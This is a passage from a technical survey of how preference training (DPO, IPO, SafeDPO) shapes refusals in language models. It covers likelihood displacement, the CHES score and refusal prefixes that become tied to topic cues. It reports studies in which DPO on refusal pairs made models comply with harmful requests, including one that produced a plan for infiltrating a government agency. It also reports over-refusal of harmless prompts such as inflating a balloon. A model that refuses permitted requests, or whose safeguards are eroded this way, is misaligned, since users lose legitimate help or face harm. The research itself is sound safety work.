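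Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much a surface feature reveals about the label. If a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and a share $p_r$ of rejected ones have the feature, a classifier that sees only this feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Their proof assumes that the two responses are independent, but the formula holds without this, because dependence changes only how often both responses have the feature or both lack it. If 95% of chosen responses and 2% of rejected ones open with a stock refusal, the opening alone identifies the chosen response 96.5% of the time. At the rates Kadadekar found in PKU-SafeRLHF (3.2% and 0.5%), it does so only 51% of the time. A refusal prefix can therefore be a strong cue in a dataset of template refusals and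 nearly useless in a common safety dataset.

Curci and colleagues found that training on responses from many models worked better than training on responses from a single pair of models. A dataset with many sources raised a small OLMo-2 model's average score on four general benchmarks by 4.8 points. Datasets in which a larger model always wrote the chosen response and a smaller one the rejected response barely changed its score. In *More is Less*, a pool of models also did better than assigning one source to each label, but for safety, a model's own responses did better still.

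Training on a model's own responses also seems to work better outside safety. In *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, responses from the 3-billion-parameter model Aya improved Aya itself in 11 of 14 settings. Aya's responses improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. Since the data worked for Aya, low quality alone probably doesn't explain EuroLLM-9B's limited gains.

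Some developers already build safety data this way. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several responses from the SFT model, having an AI judge score their safety, and dropping any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. These rules control which model wrote the responses and limit the difference in length, but they don't control how the responses begin.

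### Human-written and self-generated refusals

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, compared two sources of refusals. They trained a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at the video company Bilibili with SFT and then DPO. For safety pairs, the rejected response came from the SFT model. The chosen response was either a human-written refusal from a collection or one that the SFT model generated with a system prompt instructing it to refuse.

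Li and colleagues report that human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, a loss of abilities it had learned earlier. They report that self-generated refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects, and they adopted the self-generated version. They give no refusal rates, perplexities or measurements of forgetting for either version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

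Their explanation is that human-written refusals have high perplexity under the SFT model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so at a perplexity of 10 the typical token has a probability of 0.1. The $1-p$ push on such a token is 0.9, compared with 0.4 for a token with a probability of 0.6. Over a 25-token refusal, the pushes total 22.5 in the first case and 10 in the second.

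Unlikely tokens also leave more room for the margin to grow. Raising the probability of all 25 tokens from 0.1 to nearly 1 can add as much as 57.6 to the margin, while starting from 0.6 adds at most 12.8. DPO can therefore reduce the loss a great deal by teaching the model the exact wording of a human-written refusal. Larger changes to the model's parameters are more likely to disturb its other abilities.

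The example pair in the report's appendix suggests a further explanation. The prompt asks for help with creating a computer virus. The human-written refusal is "I am sorry, but I cannot answer this question for now", followed by an invitation to ask another question, and would fit any prompt. The self-generated refusal begins, "I cannot provide steps or guidance for creating computer viruses", then explains the damage viruses cause, mentions that spreading them is illegal and suggests ways to protect a computer. If the collection consists of generic refusals like the first one, updates from different pairs would reinforce the same text whatever the prompt, which could raise the refusal rate even at low perplexity.

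Both kinds of refusal begin with a refusal prefix, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference in results. Self-generated refusals might concentrate learning more strongly in that prefix. The SFT model can easily predict how its own refusals continue, so their later tokens get only small updates. The training that had fewer side effects may therefore also have been shallower, but the comparison did not test this.

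### Changing only the refusal prefix

None of these experiments changes the refusal prefix while keeping the rest of the pair fixed. A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no experiment that does this and measures the result at each position. *Refuse without Refusal* comes closest. It trains models on refusal statements, rationales or both, but compares how often they wrongly refuse rather than where their predictions change.

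A suitable experiment would build three datasets from the same harmful prompts, compliant responses and rationales for refusing. In the first, every chosen response would begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't". The second would use many different refusal openings, and the third would begin each chosen response directly with the rationale. Researchers could train on each dataset with DPO and with SFT and compare the KL curves. They would also need the token probabilities from before training, because changing the prefix changes how predictable the same rationale is.

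Comparing shared and varied openings would separate two possible causes of the concentration at the start of the response. DPO pushes at full strength on the first differing token in every version, but the pushes from all pairs favour the same words only when the responses share a prefix. If this repetition is the main cause, varying the opening should greatly reduce the peak in divergence at the start. If the full-strength push is enough, the peak should remain with varied openings and be higher after DPO than after SFT.

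## Experiments in which both responses are refusals

When a chat model already refuses most harmful requests, a developer who samples both responses from it will often get two refusals. DPO then trains the model to prefer one refusal to the other. Razin and colleagues found that training on such pairs can make a model refuse far less often.

### How the chosen response can lose probability

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports large likelihood displacement in GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. A thousand passes is far more than developers normally use, but the average for the chosen responses had already fallen by 33 by the hundredth pass.

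Razin and colleagues, who coined the term, measure displacement as an average over the training data. They call displacement benign if the probability lost by the chosen response goes to responses about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. If the chosen response is a refusal, a shift to other refusals is benign and a shift to compliance is catastrophic.

### One-word answers

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it would say a given statement. Some of the statements endorse the idea that the end justifies the means. They first trained three models on one-word answers with SFT, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

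| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability went mainly to variants such as lowercase "yes", which the tokenizer treats as separate tokens. Words with the opposite meaning gained probability when the preferred and dispreferred words had similar meanings.

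Some of these shifts were temporary. After five steps of training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the top gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25, lower-case and spaced forms of "no" had overtaken it, and they held most of the probability at step 100. Long training on one prompt can therefore undo a catastrophic shift, but practical training rarely repeats a prompt so often. In Llama-3-8B, by contrast, "Sure" dipped during training but ended 0.86 above its starting probability.

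### Why similar tokens fall together

The DPO update moves the shared hidden vector in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-}$, which affects every logit at the first differing token. The chosen token therefore does not always become more likely, as it would if the logits could move independently. By Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues, the one-token counterpart of their Theorem 7, the other tokens that gain most in log-probability are those whose unembeddings point furthest in that direction.

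Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, as an invented example with one-dimensional vectors shows. Suppose the unembeddings are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so DPO increases the hidden value. An increase of one unit changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
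|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| No | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The margin has grown by 1, yet "No" has lost more than a third of its probability.

Theorem 1 describes when the chosen token loses. Written out in full, its log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$m - (1 - p^+ + p^-)\left\langle \mathbf{W}_{y^+}, \mathbf{W}_{y^-} \right\rangle - \sum_{z \neq y^+,\, y^-} p_z \left\langle \mathbf{W}_z, \mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-} \right\rangle,$$

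where $p^+$, $p^-$ and $p_z$ are the current probabilities of the chosen, rejected and other tokens. The term $m$ is never negative and includes the benefit from updating the unembeddings themselves. The chosen token loses probability if similarity to the rejected token, together with the pull towards other likely tokens, outweighs $m$.

Measurements of the unembeddings fit this account. For all six combinations in the first table, the part of the difference vector perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding was longer than the part parallel to it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had a length of 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16. The update therefore moved the hidden vector mostly perpendicular to the unembedding of "No".

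The chosen response's decline depends on the movement of the hidden vector. Razin and colleagues prove that if training adjusts only the unembeddings, the chosen token in a one-token pair never becomes less likely. This weakens a rival explanation by Ren and Sutherland, called the squeezing effect, in which pushing down the rejected response sends probability to whatever is already most likely. They derived the effect for a model with a fixed hidden vector, where the upward push on the chosen token is enough to prevent its decline. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports such a concentration in Pythia-410M, a small language model, while chosen and rejected responses both declined. Squeezing may therefore help explain where the lost probability goes, but the chosen response's decline must have another cause.

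### Whole responses and the CHES score

For longer responses, Theorem 3 adds the hidden vectors at every position. Write $\mathbf{h}^+_k$ for the vector from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, and $\mathbf{h}^-_k$ for its counterpart in the rejected response. The chosen response loses more log-probability the larger the value of

$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'} \left\langle \mathbf{h}^+_k, \mathbf{h}^-_{k'} \right\rangle - \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'} \left\langle \mathbf{h}^+_k, \mathbf{h}^+_{k'} \right\rangle.$$

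Each coefficient $\alpha$ is the inner product of the logit pushes at two positions. More than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. They therefore set every coefficient to 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \left\langle \mathbf{H}^+, \mathbf{H}^- \right\rangle - \|\mathbf{H}^+\|^2, \qquad \mathbf{H}^{\pm} = \sum_k \mathbf{h}^{\pm}_k.$$

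A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The simplification gives the first differing token no more weight than the fiftieth, so the score can identify a harmful pair but not which tokens are responsible.

To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their last hidden vectors predicted displacement.

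Length also affects the score. If every inner product were 1, a 50-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one would score $50 \times 100 - 50^2 = 2{,}500$, and swapping them would give −5,000. In their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues divided the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the chosen response's length, which would give both examples a score of zero.

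### Two chat models trained to refuse

The safety experiment used the chat models Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 435 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals. Each model generated two responses to every request. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals.

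Razin and colleagues then ran DPO for one pass over 85% of the requests. On these, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it fell similarly on the remaining requests. The data contained no harmless requests or rewards for helpfulness that might explain the drop. The reward model also didn't cause the drop by favouring softer refusals, because breaking ties at random led to similar results.

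In one example, Gemma initially refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. The chosen response began "I cannot provide a detailed outline" and the rejected one "I cannot provide guidance". After DPO, the model answered with a plan.

These two refusals share their first three words, so the gradients on those words cancel. The gradient is +1 on "a" and −1 on "guidance", and neither word makes the response more of a refusal. If the preferred response opened with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure", the same gradients would directly favour refusing. DPO on two refusals therefore gives no direct signal for the shared opening, and it penalises the rest of the rejected response even though that response closely resembles the preferred one.

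Where the openings do differ, the updates may still cancel out across the dataset. One pair may train the model to prefer "I can't" to "I cannot" and another may train the reverse, and each update usually affects the model's response to the other prompt too.

The models' openings must still have changed in many cases. The prefix test by Qi and colleagues showed that even a base model mostly avoids harmful answers after "I cannot", so a model that starts complying has probably stopped beginning that way. Updates to later words may have changed the opening through shared parameters, but Razin and colleagues report log-probabilities only for whole responses, so we cannot tell from their results how the openings changed.

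When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs with two non-refusals, the refusal rate fell as it had on the full dataset, so penalising refusals cannot be the whole explanation either. Similarity between the two responses can explain why the chosen one loses probability, but their theory doesn't predict that compliance in general will become more likely. Part of the fall may come from fine-tuning itself, because earlier studies found that SFT on seemingly harmless data can weaken refusals. Running the same amount of DPO on ordinary requests would help show how much of the fall comes from fine-tuning itself.

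Identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared loss minimized at a fixed margin, also lowered refusal rates in this experiment, so the effect is not specific to the DPO loss.

By contrast, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) used DPO with refusals preferred to compliant responses in Hausa. After SFT and DPO, the models still refused every harmful test prompt and wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones. However, 94–95% of their refusals were rated low quality, whereas after SFT alone, 32% or 45% were rated medium or high, depending on the data. This would be consistent with DPO shifting probability from well-written refusals to poor ones, but quality ratings alone cannot establish that.

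### Three ways to prevent the drop

Razin and colleagues tried adding an SFT term, training on a small selection of pairs with low CHES scores, and training on "gold" pairs made from various models' responses that humans had labelled as refusals or non-refusals. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
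|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

The SFT term adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ to the loss. It always pushes up the probability of the chosen response, and it gives a shared refusal prefix the direct signal that DPO lacks. Selecting pairs still raised refusals more than adding this term did, although it made the chosen responses less likely. Most of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also checks which responses became more likely.

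The selected 5% is about 18 pairs, fewer than the batch size of 32, so one pass over them takes a single update, compared with about 12 for the full data. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but is unlikely to explain why they rose. The comparison doesn't include a random 5% of the pairs, which would be a useful control. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

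Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs in which both responses were refusals or both were non-refusals. The judge's labels already identify these mixed pairs, so a developer might get much of the benefit of selecting by CHES score without calculating it.

The gold pairs differ from the original data in more than distinctness. Their chosen responses came from other models and probably started with lower probabilities, which left more room for them to rise. Razin and colleagues also chose the highest learning rate that gave stable training on each dataset, and this rate was five times lower for the gold pairs.

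### Reducing the penalty on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, change the loss instead of the data. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

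Their Theorem 2.1 compares one step of this method with one step of DPO. The difference in the chosen response's log-probability is $(1-f)$ times a weighted average of

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

If this product is positive, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one, and a weaker push on the rejected response reduces this effect. The product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs in a Llama 3 model after SFT. However, a weaker push usually also leaves a smaller margin. The corresponding term for the margin is the same product minus the squared size of the rejected response's gradient, and it was negative for 81.7% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping $f$ close to 1.

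In reported experiments on general preference data, the changed loss, which multiplies the rejected response's term by $f$, gave higher chosen probabilities than DPO and better scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. When both responses are refusals, the gradients on their shared prefix would no longer cancel completely, and each prefix token would get $(1-f)$ times the push that SFT would give it. If $f$ is 0.95 and "I" has a probability of 0.7, that push is only $(1-0.95)(1-0.7) = 0.015$, but it favours the same opening in every pair that shares it.

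### Evidence from later and larger models

The largest model in the refusal experiment is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A limited search of work up to October 2026 found no study that repeated the experiment on a larger model. Recent papers mostly study displacement on general data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracks displacement in the same Llama model during training on summaries of Reddit posts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and suggests using similar pairs for local information instead of directly optimising a margin on them.

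Other results concern the remedies. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), chosen probability declined little under a loss with an SFT term, but the paper did not test whether it would have declined more without that term. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding pairs that are difficult or cause displacement. Its method, which trains on easier pairs before harder ones, outperformed earlier remedies when applied to Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. That result concerns general response quality, so discarding such pairs could still be worthwhile for refusals.

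DPO does not always reduce refusals in larger models. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that OLMo-32B refused sensitive cultural questions more often after each training stage, including DPO, which followed SFT and left the refusal rate at 18.6%. It is unclear how many of that model's preference pairs contained two refusals, so the increase doesn't establish that larger models are less prone to displacement.

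## Evidence that refusal prefixes become tied to topic cues

One explanation for over-refusal is that models learn to associate refusal prefixes with topic cues. Harmful requests in safety data concentrate on certain subjects, such as weapons and drugs, so the refusals do too. The model must choose the first token of its response from the prompt alone. If a cue such as the word "bomb" is enough to predict that the response opens with "Sorry", the model can learn to produce the prefix without learning to recognise harm. It would then refuse harmless prompts that contain the same cue.

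The safe XSTest prompt "How do I blow up a balloon?" shows the kind of mistake this predicts. A harmful counterpart would be "How do I blow up a house?" In *Refuse without Refusal*, a Llama model trained on ordinary refusals apologises and refuses both, even rejecting the balloon prompt on the grounds that it can't help with anything that "could potentially cause harm or damage". The prompts differ only in their last word, so a model that reacts to "blow up" refuses the safe prompt as well as the harmful one.

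Experiments support parts of this explanation, but the most direct ones used SFT, so they do not show whether DPO strengthens the effect.

### How a refusal spreads from one prompt to another

Developers build refusal pairs from harmful prompts, so the refusals cluster around certain subjects. It is less clear how closely individual words track refusals, and a limited search up to October 2026 found no counts of how often they occur together in a preference dataset. Suppose "kill" appears in 20 of a training set's 256 harmful prompts and 2 of its 1,024 ordinary ones. A model that refuses every prompt containing "kill" would be right on 20 of those 22 prompts but wrong on every harmless test prompt about killing a computer process.

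In the one-token theory of Razin and colleagues, training on a preference pair affects other prompts in proportion to the inner product of their hidden vectors with that of the pair's prompt, so a refusal can spread to a harmless prompt that shares a cue with a harmful one. In a simplified example, each hidden vector has three entries. The first is 1 for every prompt, the second is 1 if the prompt contains "blow up", and the third is 1 if the goal is harmful. The house prompt is then (1, 1, 1), the balloon prompt (1, 1, 0) and a request for a cake recipe (1, 0, 0). The table shows how strongly the first update pushes the model towards "Sorry" after each prompt, in arbitrary units.

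| Training pairs | House | Balloon | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse house | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Refuse house, answer recipe | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse house, answer balloon | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding an ordinary harmless request removes the push on the recipe, but the balloon still gets half the house's push. Removing the balloon's push requires a harmless request with the same cue. The problem is worse if the model represents harmful intent more weakly than wording. For example, if the third entry for the house is 0.5, the balloon gets 80% of the house's push in the second row.

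*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines this kind of similarity in real models, using GPT-4o to remove only the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts. The paper calls the remaining text a refusal trigger. In the models' hidden states, harmless prompts that the models refused were closer to these triggers than harmless prompts that they answered were. The innocent wording in a harmful request, and not only its alarming words, may therefore become a topic cue for refusal.

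When two prompts have similar hidden states and the model refuses both, it is hard to tell whether the similarity causes the refusals or results from them, because the hidden state just before the first token may already reflect a coming refusal. Comparing hidden states from before safety training would avoid this ambiguity.

### What the first hidden state predicts

*Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* (2025) trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on hidden states at the first token of the response. On new examples, the classifier predicted with 93.1% accuracy whether the model would refuse. Altering these hidden states could also reverse the model's decision, so they influence refusals as well as predict them.

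Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found something similar in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. A classifier predicted refusal from the hidden state at the first token of that reasoning with an AUROC of at least 0.85, meaning that it ranks a prompt the model goes on to refuse above one it answers at least 85% of the time. The reasoning that follows could change the decision, but apparently it often does not.

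Both results are consistent with refusal being largely determined before the model writes anything, but they do not show that a topic cue determines it. A classifier could reach 93% by detecting harmful intent, the subject or a mixture of the two, as long as both correlate with refusals in the test set. A harder test would use only harmless prompts that share a risky word and measure how well the classifier predicts which of them the model refuses. Isolating DPO's contribution would also require taking the same measurement before and after DPO.

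### Which differences DPO learns first

When training data contains both harmful and harmless prompts, the model has to learn which prompt features should lead to "Sorry". *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) develops an early theory of what DPO learns first. In its setup, each prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement, and each response is a single token. The chosen response is "Yes" for statements that fit a certain persona and "No" for statements that go against it.

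In the theory, only the unembeddings change. At the first step, every pair has the same weight. A statement that calls for "Yes" moves the difference between the unembeddings of "Yes" and "No" towards its own hidden vector, and a statement that calls for "No" moves it the opposite way. With equal numbers of both, the update is proportional to

$$b = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average hidden vectors of the two groups. The length of $b$ is the behaviour's distinguishability. If training combines several behaviours, the first update is proportional to the average $\bar b$ of their differences, and behaviour $i$ improves in proportion to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. Im and Li rescale this product to get what they call the priority level:

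$$P_i = \frac{\bar b \cdot b_i}{\|\bar b\|\,\|b_*\|},$$

where $b_*$ is the longest of the differences. Suppose that two behaviours have perpendicular differences with lengths of 2 and 1. The first update then improves the more distinguishable behaviour four times as much as the other.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals if "Sorry" and "Sure" replace "Yes" and "No". Suppose a feature such as "mentions violence or drugs" appears in 90% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. If all features are equally strong in the hidden vectors, this one enters $b$ with a weight of 0.88, close to the weight of 1 for a perfect indicator of harmful intent. A phrase such as "blow up", which appears in 1% of harmful prompts and almost no harmless ones, has a weight of about 0.01. DPO should therefore learn a broad topic much faster than a single phrase.

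Im and Li's Theorem 4.1 limits how far the unembedding matrix $W_U$ can move in $t$ steps:

$$\|W_U(t) - W_U(0)\| \le 6\beta'\eta\, t\, d^{\Delta - 1/2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden vector, $d^\Delta$ is the distinguishability, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta'$ is $\beta\sqrt{d}$. This upper bound allows faster learning for more distinguishable behaviours but doesn't guarantee it. Theorem 4.2 guarantees a minimum rate at which the model's decision boundary improves if the statements in each group vary little around their average.

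To test the theory, Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on five personas, each with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that do not. The loss fell faster for more distinguishable personas, whether they trained only the unembeddings or the whole model. When they trained two behaviours together, the one with the higher priority level improved faster if the gap in priority was large, and the two improved at similar rates if it was small. DPO on the whole model also moved the hidden vectors of statements that fit a persona further from those of statements that do not. If harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly in topic, DPO might make the topic more prominent in the same way, though Im and Li did not test this.

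None of these behaviours involves refusals, and the personas may differ in ways other than distinguishability. Each persona is also a separate task, whereas topic and intent are alternative explanations for the same refusals. In *What Do LLMs Learn First?*, Li, Wang and Zhao (2026) report that models trained with DPO learned to handle complex prompts early in training, but learned to choose between hard-to-rank responses more gradually. A refusal and a compliant answer are usually easy to tell apart, so a model might learn to choose between them early.

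### Removing the refusal statement

The best evidence on the prefix itself comes from *Refuse without Refusal*, which varies the responses and keeps the prompts fixed. The researchers used SFT to train the base versions of four models on 1,024 ordinary examples from Alpaca and 256 responses to harmful prompts. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote each of the 256 responses as a refusal statement followed by a rationale, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal. The researchers made three versions of the data, one with both parts, one with only the statement and one with only the rationale.

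The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model complied with and the percentage of harmless prompts it refused. MaliciousInstruct contains harmful requests, and OKTest contains harmless ones that resemble them. An AI judge scored the responses, counting partial and evasive answers to harmless prompts as refusals.

| Model | Training response | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, MaliciousInstruct | Refused, XSTest | Refused, OKTest |
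|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and rationale | 2 | 2 | 61 | 59 |
| | Statement only | 3 | 2 | 52 | 56 |
| | Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 29 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | Statement and rationale | 1 | 0 | 51 | 45 |
| | Statement only | 5 | 1 | 44 | 47 |
| | Rationale only | 4 | 6 | 25 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statement and rationale | 1 | 3 | 56 | 49 |
| | Statement only | 1 | 0 | 50 | 44 |
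| | Rationale only | 0 | 3 | 32 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Statement and rationale | 2 | 2 | 63 | 45 |
| | Statement only | 1 | 0 | 69 | 49 |
| | Rationale only | 3 | 3 | 35 | 24 |

Removing the statement lowered average over-refusal on XSTest from 58% to 30%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below, although it rose slightly on MaliciousInstruct for three of the models. The same pattern held for models with about 70 billion parameters and for training sets with up to 2,048 refusals. One-sentence rationales about as long as the statements also led to much less over-refusal, so length does not explain the difference.

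Over-refusal also depended on the statement's position. When the statement came at the end of the response, the average over-refusal rate on XSTest was 41%. Moving it to the beginning accounted for about 60% of the increase over rationales alone on XSTest and about 40% on OKTest. Even at the end, the statement made models refuse more than rationales alone did.

A response that starts without a refusal prefix can still become either a refusal or a helpful answer. For example, "Blowing up a" can continue with "house is illegal" or "balloon is easy", whereas "I'm sorry" leaves few ways to give a helpful answer. Consistent with this, rationales that name the requested action led to 23% over-refusal on XSTest, compared with 36% for rationales that use only general phrases such as "this kind of behavior". However, the model processes the whole prompt before it generates a response, so it could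 in principle distinguish the two requests at the first token.

The model's choice of first token also varied much less after training with refusal statements. For Llama on AdvBench, the entropy of the first token, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, was 0.04 after training on statements and rationales and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. The first value is roughly equivalent to having one option, and the second to having three equally likely ones. On XSTest, the values were 0.25 and 0.84. Part of this gap is automatic, since refusal statements tend to open with the same few words.

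To see which parts of a prompt mattered, the researchers blanked out one token at a time and recorded how this entropy changed. They classified Llama as relying on an isolated risky word in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts after training on statements and rationales, and in none after training on rationales alone. The classification requires judgement, and the test measures uncertainty about the first token rather than the probability of refusing. The results still suggest that Llama was more sensitive to surface cues when its training included statements.

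A formulaic opening raised over-refusal even without refusal wording. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, average over-refusal on XSTest was 49%, closer to the rate with refusal statements than with rationales alone. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, a model trained on rationales alone recommended epoxy putty, while one trained with the neutral opening thanked the user and recommended a plumber. If the Alpaca answers did not start with the same phrase, "Thank you for asking!" marked safety responses as reliably as "I'm sorry" would.

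The researchers also replaced the original statements with 15 different wordings. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 61% to 45% for Llama and from 51% to 37% for Mistral, but stayed at 56% for Gemma and fell only from 63% to 57% for Qwen. For Mistral, compliance on AdvBench rose from 1% to 10%. Repeating the same opening may therefore contribute to over-refusal in some models, but varying it is not a reliable remedy.

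### Attaching the statement to one word

All these versions treat every topic alike. *Refuse without Refusal* tested the link with topic cues using 256 harmful prompts, about 51 for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version of the training data, refusal statements appeared only in responses to prompts with just one of the words, and all other responses consisted of the rationale alone. The paper then tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per word.

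The table shows how many percentage points compliance fell compared with training on rationales alone, averaged over the five versions.

| Model | Harmless prompts with the chosen word | Harmless prompts with the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8 | 6.7 |

Compliance fell for the chosen word in all 20 combinations of model and word. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single compliance rate, which has a standard error of 6 or 7 points with 50 prompts. Because the versions share the same prompts and rationales, the result is direct evidence that a refusal statement can become tied to a topic cue.

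Llama's compliance with harmless prompts containing "money" also fell from 60% to 42% in each of the four versions that attached the statement to a word other than "money". Some of the over-refusal therefore reflects a broader tendency to refuse. The results cover only compliance, so they do not show how often the additional refusals opened with the statement.

### Over-refusal after DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and Suan

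Cherednichenko and Klypa tested DPO itself on eight model families. Starting from the same SFT models, they trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan. SafeDPO reverses pairs in which only the rejected response is safe, discards pairs in which both are unsafe and adds an offset to the DPO loss based on the safety labels. The table averages their percentages over the eight models.

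| Training | Harmful responses, AdvBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| DPO | 5.6 | 25.3 | 31.7 |
| IPO | 22.6 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| SafeDPO | 1.7 | 17.7 | 20.6 |
| Suan | 11.2 | 7.4 | 4.0 |

DPO raised over-refusal in every model, but by very different amounts. Over-refusal rates ranged from 13.6% for Gemma-2 to 37.4% for Mistral on XSTest, and from 11.1% to 45.4% for the same two models on OR-Bench. SafeDPO's low rate of harmful responses is partly misleading because several models trained with it also gave poor answers to ordinary requests.

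Write $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ for the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the trained model, and $\ell^+_{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell^-_{\text{ref}}$ for those under the reference model. For one pair, the Suan loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\ell^+ - \ell^- + \tau) + \beta\left[\log\cosh\frac{\ell^+ - \ell^+_{\text{ref}}}{2} + \log\cosh\frac{\ell^- - \ell^-_{\text{ref}}}{2}\right].$$

The first term compares the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses directly, without measuring gains over the reference model. Cherednichenko and Klypa set $\tau$ to 1, which gives the pair's gradient a weight of 0.27 if the responses are equally likely and 0.018 if the chosen response is already 20 times as likely. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 in both cases. The second term pulls each response back towards its probability under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this pull is at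 most 0.05, so it can outweigh the first term once the chosen response is about seven times as likely as the rejected one.

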